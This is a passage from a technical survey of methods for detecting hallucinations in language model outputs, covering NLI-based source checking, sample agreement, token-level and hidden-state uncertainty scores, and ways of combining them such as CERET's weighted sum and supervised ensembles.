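where *N* is the probability that source sentence *d* entails summary sentence $s_j$. The program finds the best supporting sentence for each part of the summary and averages the results.

To test the NLI models on their own, Falke and colleagues paired each of 373 source sentences from news articles with a correct and an incorrect summary sentence. ESIM, the best of the five models, failed to prefer the correct sentence 32.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 16.1% for human workers. One source sentence reported that a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. All five models gave a probability of at least 96% to the summary "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". The summary reuses many of the source's words,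 and NLI models of the time tended to treat shared words as a sign of entailment.

Falke and colleagues got mixed results when they used NLI models to choose between whole summaries. For 107 articles that each had both correct and incorrect candidates, a model based on BERT reduced the share of incorrect choices from 42.1% to 28.0%. For 100 new articles, they had only the ESIM model available, and the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%.

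Part of the problem was that each summary sentence was compared with only one source sentence at a time. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* that a summary sentence can combine facts from several places. CERET's TodSum summaries are an extreme case, because each covers a whole dialogue in one sentence, so no single turn could entail it.

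Kryściński and colleagues instead trained a model called FactCC to compare each summary sentence with the whole article. They made about a million training examples from sentences in news articles, paraphrasing them to create supported statements and negating them or swapping names, numbers or pronouns to create unsupported ones. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported statements that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported ones that it rejects. On 503 sentences from real summaries, FactCC scored 74.2%, while a BERT model trained on ordinary NLI data scored 51.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

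FactCC was wrong on 30.0% of the 373 pairs. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) lowered this to 27.9% with a program that generates questions from the summary, answers them once from the summary and once from the article, and compares the answers.

### What source checkers achieve now

The usual test for systems that check claims against a source is now LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven sets of claims that people have compared with documents. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* defines the task as deciding whether a document logically supports a claim. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports an average balanced accuracy of 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose open model.

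By mid-November 2026, the best average on the leaderboard was 79.45%, achieved by nimble-v4-max, a 27-billion-parameter model that answers closed questions with probabilities instead of text. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report 79.51% for a system they sell that combines three commercial models. The difference of 0.06 points is far too small to show that their system is better than nimble-v4-max.

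The scores behind these averages vary widely between datasets. GauntletScore reached 91% on one set of short reasoning steps but only 60% on a set of expert questions, where the other leading systems did no better. Full-length news articles with multi-sentence summaries are also hard. The six published systems with the highest overall averages scored between 64% and 68% on them, while GauntletScore scored 76%. It caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, compared with 21 for one of its component models used alone. It correctly judged 15 summaries that this component got wrong, and eight of those depended on checking the summary one sentence at a time.

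Across all eleven sets, GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported claims and rejected 77.2% of unsupported ones. The component model alone accepted 89.1% of supported claims but rejected only 66.6% of unsupported ones.

False alarms are a further problem when most claims are supported. The largest set, RAGTruth, has 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones. GauntletScore rejected 90.8% of the unsupported claims, or about 1,150, but it also rejected 15.1% of the supported ones, or about 2,280. If a program deleted every rejected claim, about two-thirds of the claims it deleted would be supported.

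Simpler NLI scores are still a weak guide to whether a text is faithful to its source. *Faithful by Design* (2026) compared three of them with human ratings of 51 summaries of clinical trials. The best had a rank correlation of only 0.30 with the faithfulness ratings. The correlations were weakest for unsupported claims, which are the most important errors for such a checker to find.

A language model asked to grade an answer, called a judge model, can be more accurate, but this depends on the model. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared several judges with one person's labels for 492 summary sentences. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the person on 10–14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B on as many as 29%.

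Splitting a summary into claims makes the NLI model's task easier. *HalluScan* (2026) uses a language model to extract the claims, finds the most relevant source passage for each, and computes the probability that the passage entails the claim. In the TodSum example, the claim that the user wanted to book a ticket should then get a low probability when checked against the user's own reply. However, HalluScan's hallucination score is one minus the average of these probabilities, so a single error has little effect on it. If nine claims have a probability of 0.95 and one has 0.05, the score is 0.14, compared with 0.05 if all ten have a probability of 0.95.

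### Checking each claim against the other samples

When there is no source document, a program can check each claim against the model's other samples. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, call this claim-response entailment. For a claim *s* and *m* other samples $y_1$ to $y_m$, the score is

$$c(s)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}p_e(y_j,s),$$

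where $p_e(y_j,s)$ is the probability that sample $y_j$ entails the claim. This is the opposite direction to CERET's, so a detail that the other samples lack gets a low score. In the Shovell example, the claim that he died in 1707 would score 0.95 against the other two sentences, and the claim that he died in March would score 0.05. A program could then remove the month and keep the rest.

The score also depends on how it treats samples that don't mention a claim. Suppose an NLI model gives a sample a 10% chance of entailing a claim, 85% of being neutral and 5% of contradicting it. The entailment score is 0.10, so the omission counts against the claim. Another option is to score the probability that the sample does not contradict the claim, which is 0.95 here. A third is to leave out the neutral class and divide 0.10 by 0.15, which gives 0.67. Bouchard and colleagues found that plain entailment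 was the best of the three in all ten combinations of model and dataset they tested. Omission therefore seems to be useful evidence, although plain entailment also penalises a true fact that only one sample includes.

They tested five models: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model wrote 500 short biographies and answered 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For every prompt, the model produced one answer to check and ten further samples. Bouchard and colleagues compared claim-response entailment with two more complex methods that also score individual claims:

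- A graph method collects the distinct claims from all the samples and links each claim to every sample that entails it. It then measures how central the claim is in the resulting network.
- A question method, adapted from Farquhar and colleagues, turns each claim into a question, asks the model that question several times and measures how well the answers agree.

The table gives each method's AUROC averaged over the five models, using the best version of the method for each model. The last column applies the paper's cost formulas to an answer with 25 claims, which is about average.

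| Method | Biographies | Science and geography | Extra model outputs per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-response entailment | 0.77 | 0.69 | 11 |
| Graph | 0.77 | 0.69 | about 31 |
| Questions | 0.63 | 0.57 | 176 |

The graph method was ahead in eight of the ten combinations, but by less than 0.01 each time. A small difference is expected, because counting a claim's links in the graph is equivalent to claim-response entailment. The simpler method is therefore the better choice unless that difference is worth nearly three times as many model outputs.

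The question method did badly partly because many short claims don't convert into good questions. One biography contained the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, since she is also a comedian and a writer, so varied answers would not indicate an error. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" gives the answer away. Farquhar and colleagues got better results with this method, but they split their biographies into larger pieces, each containing several facts.

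Scoring whole sentences against the samples took less compute but was less accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.69 on the biographies and 0.62 on the science and geography answers. A sentence often mixes true and false claims, and one score can't separate them.

Claim-response entailment works almost as well with five samples as with ten. Going from one sample to three raised the AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07, while going beyond five added less than 0.01.

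Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models under test, produced the correctness labels in this study by comparing each claim with Wikipedia. When GPT-4o graded a sample of the same claims, it agreed with Gemini 89–92% of the time, and Gemini did not appear to favour its own answers. The science and geography questions cover only the subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles in each category, which is a more serious limitation. Models are more likely to hallucinate about obscure subjects, and the scores may not work as well for them.

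## Scoring uncertainty

Stability and entailment between candidates both measure agreement, so neither can expose an error that every candidate repeats. Uncertainty scores use other evidence, but they measure several different things. CERET's version compares an answer with the answers to other questions. Token-level scores use the probabilities the model computed while generating the answer. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, and stated confidence is a figure the model writes when asked how sure it is.

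### Neighbours from other questions

Cai and colleagues reason that a candidate is doubtful if its embedding lies among the answers to other inputs. Their program computes cross-input uncertainty as follows:

1. Embed every candidate for every input. A batch of 1,000 questions with five candidates each gives up to 5,000 embeddings.
2. Find the five nearest neighbours of each candidate, whichever question they answer.
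3. Subtract a penalty for each neighbour that answers a different question. The penalty is 1 for a neighbour at distance zero and shrinks as the distance grows.

If $x_i$ is the input that candidate $i$ answers and $N(i)$ is its set of neighbours, the score is

$$s_i=-\sum_{j\in N(i)}\frac{\mathbb{1}[x_i\neq x_j]}{1+\|e_i-e_j\|},$$

where the numerator is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The score ranges from 0, for a candidate with no foreign neighbours, down to −5. It needs no token probabilities, only the output text and an embedding model.

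The program first merges duplicate candidates, so the three copies of Shovell in the admiral example become one entry. With invented neighbours, the scores might be:

| Candidate | Neighbours from other questions | Their distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shovell | 3 | 0.5 | −3/1.5 = −2.0 |
| Russell | 5 | 0.25 | −5/1.25 = −4.0 |
| Boyle | 5 | 0.5 | −5/1.5 = −3.3 |

Shovell's other two neighbours are Russell and Boyle, which carry no penalty because they answer the same question. Shovell therefore wins.

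One reason the score may help is that a model without the relevant knowledge may fall back on stock answers. The common surname Russell could turn up in answers to many trivia questions, while Shovell would turn up in few. A summary that mentions only "train schedules, fares and nearby attractions" would fit many of the dialogues in TodSum. Used alone, the score raised Vicuna's hit rate on TriviaQA from 57.8% to 59.9%, about half the gain from stability alone.

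But the score measures how distinctive an answer is, and correct answers are often not distinctive. Suppose a batch contains six questions whose answer is Paris, and the program keeps a separate entry for each. Every "Paris" has five foreign neighbours at distance zero and gets −5, the lowest possible score. A wrong candidate such as "Lyon", with five foreign neighbours at a distance of 0.5, gets −3.3 and so ranks higher. On yes-or-no questions, both answers would score close to −5 in any large batch, so the score would hardly distinguish them.

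The ranking also depends on which other questions are in the batch. If five other questions in a naval history quiz also had Shovell among their candidates, his score would fall to −5, below Russell's, even though the admiral question and the model's answers to it had not changed. Cai and colleagues suggest batches of about 1,000 inputs to limit the computation, since 5,000 candidates already form about 12.5 million pairs. They report no test of how the choice of batch affects the results.

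A single query has no foreign neighbours, so every candidate scores 0. A live service would have to store earlier outputs for comparison, and those outputs would influence which answers it chose.

### Probabilities of the chosen tokens

Token-level scores need no other questions and no further samples. The simplest is the average log-probability of the $T$ tokens in an answer, and perplexity expresses the same information on another scale:

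$$\mathrm{AvgLogP}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t),\qquad \mathrm{Perplexity}=e^{-\mathrm{AvgLogP}}.$$

Here $p(y_t)$ is the probability of token $y_t$ given everything before it, and a lower perplexity means more confidence. For example, an answer with two tokens whose probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4 has an average log-probability of −0.51 and a perplexity of 1.67.

Token entropy instead measures how widely the model spread its probability over the whole vocabulary at each step:

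$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p_t(v)\log p_t(v).$$

If a model gives Shovell a probability of 60% and the other two names 20% each, the entropy at that step is 0.95 nats whichever name the program draws. The log-probability depends on the name, at −0.51 for Shovell and −1.61 for Russell, so it can help to choose between the names. Entropy also requires the full distribution, while log-probability requires only the probabilities of the chosen tokens.

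Both scores take little compute, but *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) notes that they are sensitive to wording. Averaging over tokens is also a problem in long outputs, where most tokens have little to do with the answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured this on 2,560 attempts by small models at 40 hard science problems, approximating entropy from the five most likely tokens. Average entropy was 0.2232 nats over the whole reasoning and 0.2237 without the answer token, so the average almost entirely reflected the other tokens.

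Scoring only the answer token did not solve the problem. The token's entropy averaged 0.0536 nats, with a median of 0.0000. This is probably because the preceding reasoning had already determined the answer, whether right or wrong.

Answer length can also distort these scores. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which length alone predicted hallucination surprisingly well. A token-level score may therefore look useful partly because it reflects length.

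### When every sample gives the same answer

Token-level evidence is most useful when agreement between samples gives no information. If five samples all have the same meaning, semantic entropy is zero whether they are right or wrong. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to tell such right and wrong answers apart using logits, the raw scores a model gives to tokens before converting them to probabilities.

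A token with logit $z$ gets a probability of $e^{z}$ divided by the sum of $e^{z}$ over the vocabulary. Adding 10 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the conversion discards the overall level. Ma and colleagues argue that this level carries information about how well training covered the subject. Their method samples several answers and groups them by meaning, as semantic entropy does, but then computes an "energy" for each group $C$:

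$$U(C)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in C}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}z_{i,t},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples, $T_i$ is the length of answer $i$ and $z_{i,t}$ is the logit of its token at position $t$. Lower energy means less uncertainty. Suppose a model gives five matching answers to each of two questions, with an average logit of 30 for the first and 18 for the second. Semantic entropy is zero for both, but the energies are −30 and −18, so the second looks riskier.

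The formula also accounts for how many samples agree. If all five admiral answers had an average logit of 20, the Shovell group would have an energy of −12 and the other two groups −4 each. Unlike semantic entropy, the formula can therefore rank the candidate answers to a question as well as score the question itself.

Ma and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B on TriviaQA and Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in Chinese. The table covers only questions on which all samples agreed, where semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.50 by definition.

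| Model and questions | Unanimous answers that were wrong | AUROC of Semantic Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese SimpleQA | 44% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 25% | 0.62 |
| ERNIE, Chinese SimpleQA | 23% | 0.59 |
| ERNIE, TriviaQA | 14% | 0.66 |

The error rate among unanimous answers matters at least as much as the improvement. Nearly half of Qwen's unanimous answers to the Chinese questions were wrong, and with an AUROC of 0.67, the energy score still misorders about a third of the pairs of right and wrong answers. Across all questions, including those where the samples disagreed, Semantic Energy raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06.

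It is also unclear whether the benefit comes from logits in particular. Average log-probability can also differ between two questions whose sampled answers are unanimous, but the main comparison included only semantic entropy as a rival method. A theoretical difficulty is that training penalises a model according to its probabilities, so it does not directly fix the overall level of the logits. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits behave like energies only because of side effects of how researchers initialise and regularise the network.

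*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines token-level evidence with disagreement between samples because each can catch errors the other misses. It finds that errors are still hard to detect when the model is consistently confident in them.

### Choosing the answer with the highest self-certainty

Flagging a doubtful question is easier for these scores than picking the best of many answers. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, looked for a token-level score that could do the second job. Self-certainty measures how far each probability distribution is from a uniform one, averaged over the $n$ tokens of an output:

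$$\text{Self-certainty}=-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\bigl(V\,p_i(j)\bigr),$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $p_i(j)$ is the probability of vocabulary item $j$ at step $i$. It is zero if all tokens are equally likely. Because every item in the vocabulary counts equally, the score depends mainly on how small the model makes the probabilities of unlikely tokens. With a vocabulary of three names, probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give a self-certainty of 1.98. Changing them to 98%, 1.99% and 0.01% raises it to 3.28, while the entropy barely moves, from 0.11 to 0.10.

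Kang and colleagues drew up to 64 outputs per problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used each score to pick one. On LiveBench-Math, a set of recent mathematics problems, accuracy kept rising up to 64 outputs with self-certainty, but levelled off or declined after 16 with the other scores. A larger pool is more likely to contain an output that a flawed score rates too highly. Perplexity, for example, favoured outputs that never reached an answer, often because the model had begun to repeat itself, and repeated text is easy to predict. Most of the other scores also favoured longer outputs, but self-certainty did not.

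Even so, self-certainty alone lost to a simple vote. Averaged over three sets of mathematics problems and one of code-reasoning problems, each with two pool sizes, the accuracies were:

| Selection rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First output with a readable answer | 47.9% |
| Highest self-certainty | 52.7% |
| Majority vote | 56.2% |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty rank | 56.5% |

The last rule is a version of the Borda count. It ranks the $N$ outputs by self-certainty and gives the output at rank $r$ a vote of $(N-r+1)^p$. Setting $p$ to 0 gives an ordinary majority vote, while with a very large $p$ the top-ranked output's answer always wins. Suppose Russell ranks first, the three Shovell answers next and Boyle last. With $p=1$, Shovell beats Russell by 9 votes (4 + 3 + 2) to 5, but with $p=3$, Russell wins by 125 to 99.

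Using ranks limits the effect of a single output with an unusually high score. Kang and colleagues also tried choosing the answer with the highest average self-certainty, which meant that one high-scoring output could beat an answer shared by dozens. On the MATH problem set, accuracy with 64 outputs fell to 32.9% under this method, compared with 63.4% for a majority vote.

The weighted vote beats plain voting by only 0.3 to 0.4 points, and the 56.5% figure is for the best of four values of $p$. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports a similar gap between the two uses of self-certainty on larger pools. With 256 outputs per problem, the rank-weighted vote has an accuracy of 79.6%, compared with 73.9% for picking the single most certain output. Self-certainty is more useful for tasks such as writing code, where nearly every output is different and voting does not work. On such tasks,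 it beat the usual method of always taking the most likely token with both models that Kang and colleagues tried.

### Asking the model whether it is right

Token-level scores measure confidence in the next token, which is only indirectly confidence that the answer is true. P(True) puts the question of truth to the model. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, developed it at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters. The program shows the model a question and one of its own answers, asks whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False, and reads off the probability of (A):

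$$P(\text{True})=p(\text{“(A)”}\mid\text{question, proposed answer, instruction}).$$

P(True) requires token probabilities and an extra call to the model for each candidate. Without worked examples in the prompt, it was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. (A score is calibrated if, for instance, 70% of the answers given a score of 70% are correct.) Adding 20 examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Models also judged their own answers less accurately than answers from smaller models, perhaps because a model tends to rate its own errors as plausible.

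Showing the model several of its other samples first helped more. In one example, the model is given the question of who was the third president of the United States and five sampled answers, two of them Thomas Jefferson, and must judge whether James Monroe is correct. The extra samples improved results on all the short-answer tasks, with smaller gains on code and long arithmetic solutions. With these samples in the prompt, P(True) is no longer independent of agreement among samples, because the model can see which answer appears most often.

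Stated confidence needs even less access. The user simply asks the model for a percentage, so the method works with any model, but the reply is often uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters whose stated confidence is near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right.

Giving most answers the same top rating can severely limit the AUROC. Suppose half of 100 answers are wrong and 90 of the 100 get the same top rating. In the best case, the ten lower ratings all go to wrong answers. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60, and it is lower if any of those ten ratings go to correct answers.

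The problem seems to lie partly in how models turn internal information into a stated number. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that one direction in a model's internal states tracks accuracy well, but that stated confidence varies along another, almost unrelated direction (cosine similarity below 0.04). Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced inflated confidence in two models to a small set of components in the middle and later layers. Both papers improved calibration by intervening on the internal states. This requires access to those states, whereas the main advantage of asking a model for its confidence is that no such access is needed.

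### Estimating uncertainty from hidden states

If a model's internal states contain information about accuracy, a program can read it without drawing more samples. In an early version of this approach, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict, from the question alone, the share of 30 sampled answers that would be correct. The AUROC was 0.864 on TriviaQA, the dataset they trained on, but only 0.624 on the GSM8K arithmetic problems.

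In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen, Han and colleagues predicted disagreement among a model's answers instead of correctness. They sampled ten answers to each training question, computed the semantic entropy of those answers and labelled it high or low. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict this label from the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer computes at one token. Training doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The trained probe needs only one output, or even just the question, instead of ten more samples.

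The probes predicted high or low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. The task was too easy on one biomedical set because it contained many yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings and so tend to have low entropy. A better test was to give Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although the probe had not been trained on such passages.

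These probes detected wrong answers on unfamiliar question sets better than probes trained on correctness, by 2 to 11 points of AUROC depending on the model. They did not perform as well as semantic entropy itself and, like it, probably miss errors that the model always repeats.

Later work has extended the idea. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), for example, applied it to names and other entities in long answers. But probes have done little better than voting at choosing between candidates. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) drew 32 answers per question from Qwen3-14B and picked the one with the highest probe score. Accuracy on TriviaQA was 77.8%, compared with 77.1% for a majority vote and 87.9% for the oracle. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, accuracy was 45.8% for the probe, 49.2% for the vote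 and 69.5% for the oracle.

### The scores on the same questions

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares many of these scores using the same answers, samples and correctness labels. The table gives averages over four models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on eight question-answering datasets.

| Score | What it needs | Average AUROC | Range over the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
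| Semantic entropy | Five samples and token probabilities | 0.62 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Stated confidence | Text only | 0.64 | 0.62–0.68 |
| NLI check against other samples | Text of five samples | 0.67 | 0.63–0.74 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities of one answer | 0.70 | 0.67–0.76 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states and a trained probe | 0.71 | 0.65–0.81 |
| P(True) | Token probabilities from an extra call | 0.73 | 0.68–0.77 |
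| Probe trained on correctness | Hidden states and labelled answers | 0.78 | 0.74–0.81 |

The probe trained on correctness had an advantage because Li and colleagues trained it on labelled answers from the same datasets they tested it on. Kossen and colleagues' results suggest that it would lose much of its lead on unfamiliar questions.

Semantic entropy's last place is harder to reconcile with the average of 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported. Part of the gap may be because Li and colleagues used five samples rather than ten, and because two of their eight sets are multiple-choice, where there is little to gain from grouping answers by meaning. Perplexity beat both sampling methods on average even though it uses a single answer, so where token probabilities are available, a method that needs extra samples should be shown to outperform perplexity on the same questions.

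## Combining the scores into one number

Stability, entailment and uncertainty scores use partly different evidence, so a combined score may be right when one of them is wrong. Combining them requires putting them on comparable scales and choosing a weight for each. Both steps are easier with labelled data, meaning answers that someone has marked as right or wrong.

### CERET's weighted sum

CERET first passes each score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

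$$\sigma_u(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-ux}}.$$

The scale $u$ is positive and controls how steep the curve is. Each of the three scores has its own. CERET then takes a weighted sum of the results:

$$s=\alpha\,\sigma(s_{sta})+\beta\,\sigma(s_{ent})+\gamma\,\sigma(s_{unc}),\qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma=1,\quad \alpha,\beta,\gamma\ge 0.$$

Cai and colleagues found the weights by trying values in steps of 0.1 on labelled validation data. This gives 66 combinations of three weights, including those that put zero weight on one or two of the scores.

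The table completes the admiral example with the invented scores from the previous sections, a scale of 1 throughout and equal weights. Each cell shows a score before and after the sigmoid.

| Candidate | Stability | Entailment | Cross-input uncertainty | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shovell | −0.28 → 0.43 | 0.40 → 0.60 | −2.00 → 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Boyle | −0.82 → 0.31 | 0.04 → 0.51 | −3.33 → 0.03 | 0.28 |
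| Russell | −0.82 → 0.31 | 0.04 → 0.51 | −4.00 → 0.02 | 0.28 |

Shovell leads on all three scores, so he would win with any scales and weights the rule allows. The scales and weights affect the result only when different candidates lead on different scores.

The table also shows that each score uses only half of the sigmoid's range. Stability and cross-input uncertainty are never positive, so they never exceed 0.5 after the sigmoid. Entailment is never negative when the length penalty is off, so it never falls below 0.5. Under these limits, the top summary's total of 0.83 in the TodSum example requires an entailment weight of at least 0.66, but the bottom summary's 0.12 requires a weight of at most 0.24. No single set of weights satisfies both conditions, so the program must have shifted or rescaled the scores in a way the printed formula omits. The released code is therefore a better starting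 point than the formula for reproducing the results.

### Why the weights do not show importance

Suppose summary A is more stable than summary B, but B entails more of the other candidates. Cross-input uncertainty has zero weight in this example to keep the arithmetic short.

| Scales and weights | Summary A (stability −0.3, entailment 0.3) | Summary B (stability −0.6, entailment 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
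| Both scales 1, equal weights | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Stability scale 3, equal weights | 0.432 | 0.394 |
| Stability scale 3, weights 0.4 for stability and 0.6 for entailment | 0.460 | 0.444 |

The summaries tie at first. Tripling the scale of stability makes A win, and A still wins when entailment has the larger weight. Stability decided the result in the last row, although someone who saw only the weights would conclude that entailment mattered more.

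A score's influence on the choice between two candidates is its weight multiplied by the gap between them after the sigmoid, and a larger scale can widen or narrow that gap. In the admiral example, raising the scale of entailment from 1 to 5 increases Shovell's lead over Russell on that score from 0.09 to 0.33. Raising the scale of cross-input uncertainty from 1 to 3 cuts his lead on that score from 0.10 to 0.002, because both candidates now lie on the flat tail of the sigmoid. Cross-input uncertainty then has almost no influence, even though its weight is still one third.

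Cai and colleagues do not report the scales they used, so their weights alone could not show which score mattered most. A better test is to remove one score at a time and measure the effect on the results.

### "Zero-shot" with labels

Choosing CERET's weights requires reference summaries or accepted answers for the task, although Cai and colleagues describe the method as "zero-shot" and say that it needs no domain-specific training data. Their description is true of the language model and the two auxiliary models, which they used unchanged. For question answering, they split each official validation set in half, tuned the weights on one half and tested on the other. The tuning questions therefore came from the same source as the test questions, an advantage that a new application may not have.

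In an example run from the code that Cai and colleagues released, using tuned weights instead of equal ones raised the ROUGE-1 score from 34.7 to 35.3 out of 100. The run used part of DialogSum, a set of everyday conversations with reference summaries. It appears to tune and evaluate on the same conversations, so even this small gain is probably an overestimate.

Some of the gain may also come from choosing shorter summaries. The chosen summaries averaged 42 words with equal weights and 36 with tuned weights, while the references averaged 21. BERTScore's precision, which falls when a summary contains material that the reference lacks, rose from 22.0 to 25.2 with tuning, while its recall fell slightly. Tuning may therefore have favoured summaries closer in length to the references rather than the most accurate ones.

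### Standardising the scores

Most research on other rules is about flagging doubtful answers, and a rule that does this well may be poor at choosing between candidates. For example, adding semantic entropy to CERET's sum would never change which candidate is chosen, because all candidates for a question share the same semantic entropy.

A simple alternative to the sigmoid is the z-score, which subtracts a score's mean $\mu$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$:

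$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

A program can estimate each score's mean and standard deviation from a batch of unlabelled answers and use them to convert the score to a z-score. A z-score of 2 means the score is two standard deviations above its mean, whatever its original units.

In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) compared several rules for combining 19 scores. They used 100 extra questions to standardise the scores and fit the rules. The table gives each rule's prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), where 1 is perfect.

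| Rule | Needs labels | TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA, GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score | To identify it | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Average of raw scores | No | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Average of z-scores | No | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Linear model on raw scores | Yes | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Linear model on calibrated scores | Yes | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
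| Single decision tree | Yes | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Averaging raw scores works badly because the scores with the largest numbers dominate. Taking the highest raw score is worse still, with a PRR of 0.09 and −0.02 for Llama on the two question sets. Standardising the scores first fixes most of the problem, but the average of z-scores beat the best single score in only one of the four cases and was clearly worse for Llama on arithmetic. It is still a reasonable choice without labels, because finding the best single score requires them.

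A linear model did fairly well even on raw scores, since its fitted coefficients compensate for differences in scale, but it did best on calibrated scores. Bakman and colleagues calibrated the scores with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function that maps each score to the share of answers that are correct.

### Tuned averages in the UQLM toolkit

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) define every score on the same scale, from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more confidence. They combine the scores in a weighted average whose weights, as in CERET, are non-negative and add to one, but they tune the weights to separate right answers from wrong ones. They can choose the weights that maximise AUROC and then set the threshold for flagging answers, or tune the weights and threshold together.

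They tested the method on 1,000 questions from each of six sets. With answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro, the tuned average ranked first or second by AUROC on four of them. The results are less impressive on F1, which balances the share of accepted answers that are correct against the share of correct answers that the program accepts. The combination beat the best single score on GSM8K (0.62 against 0.58), tied with it on two sets and was slightly behind on the other three. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the combination, because the best single score differed from set to set and a user would not know in advance which one to choose.

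*UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free Python toolkit that includes this method. Users can keep the default weights, set their own or have the toolkit tune them. Tuning requires a list of questions with ideal answers. Unless the user supplies a grading function, the model under test grades its own answers against that list, so some of the grades are worth checking by hand.

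### Logistic regression and random forests

Logistic regression reverses CERET's order of operations. It adds up the scores first and applies a single sigmoid to the total:

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1s_1+\dots+w_Ks_K)}}.$$

It doesn't need a separate scale for each score, because the coefficients $w_1,\dots,w_K$ serve as both scale and weight. They can also be negative, which CERET doesn't allow.

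A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. Trees can learn rules that no weighted sum can express, such as relying on agreement only when P(True) is also high. A single tree is unstable with little data, which probably explains its poor results in the table above, and averaging many trees reduces that instability. Gradient boosting also uses many trees but adds them one after another, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

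Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, compared these three methods and the tuned weighted average. The answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on nine datasets:

- five sets of 1,000 questions with short answers, covering mathematics, factual recall and reading comprehension
- two sets of Python programming problems, which they merged for the main test
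- two sets of requests for a paragraph of facts, one about rivers and one about edible mushrooms, which they scored claim by claim.

They drew ten extra samples per prompt and repeated each test on 25 random splits, training on 70% of the data and testing on the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the short answers. On a sample of 400, it agreed with one human grader 98.8% of the time and with another 96.2% of the time. The two humans agreed with each other 97.5% of the time.

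The best trained combination had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 settings (four models on eight datasets). In the other two, it tied or was 0.01 behind. Chauhan and colleagues point out that the best single score was chosen using the test data, which favours it. But they also report only the best of four combining methods for each setting, which favours the combinations, though less.

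A method can win 30 of 32 comparisons by small margins. The table averages the short-answer results over the four models. "Text only" means the combination uses no token probabilities.

| Dataset | Best single score | Best combination | Best text-only combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| OpenR1-Math | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
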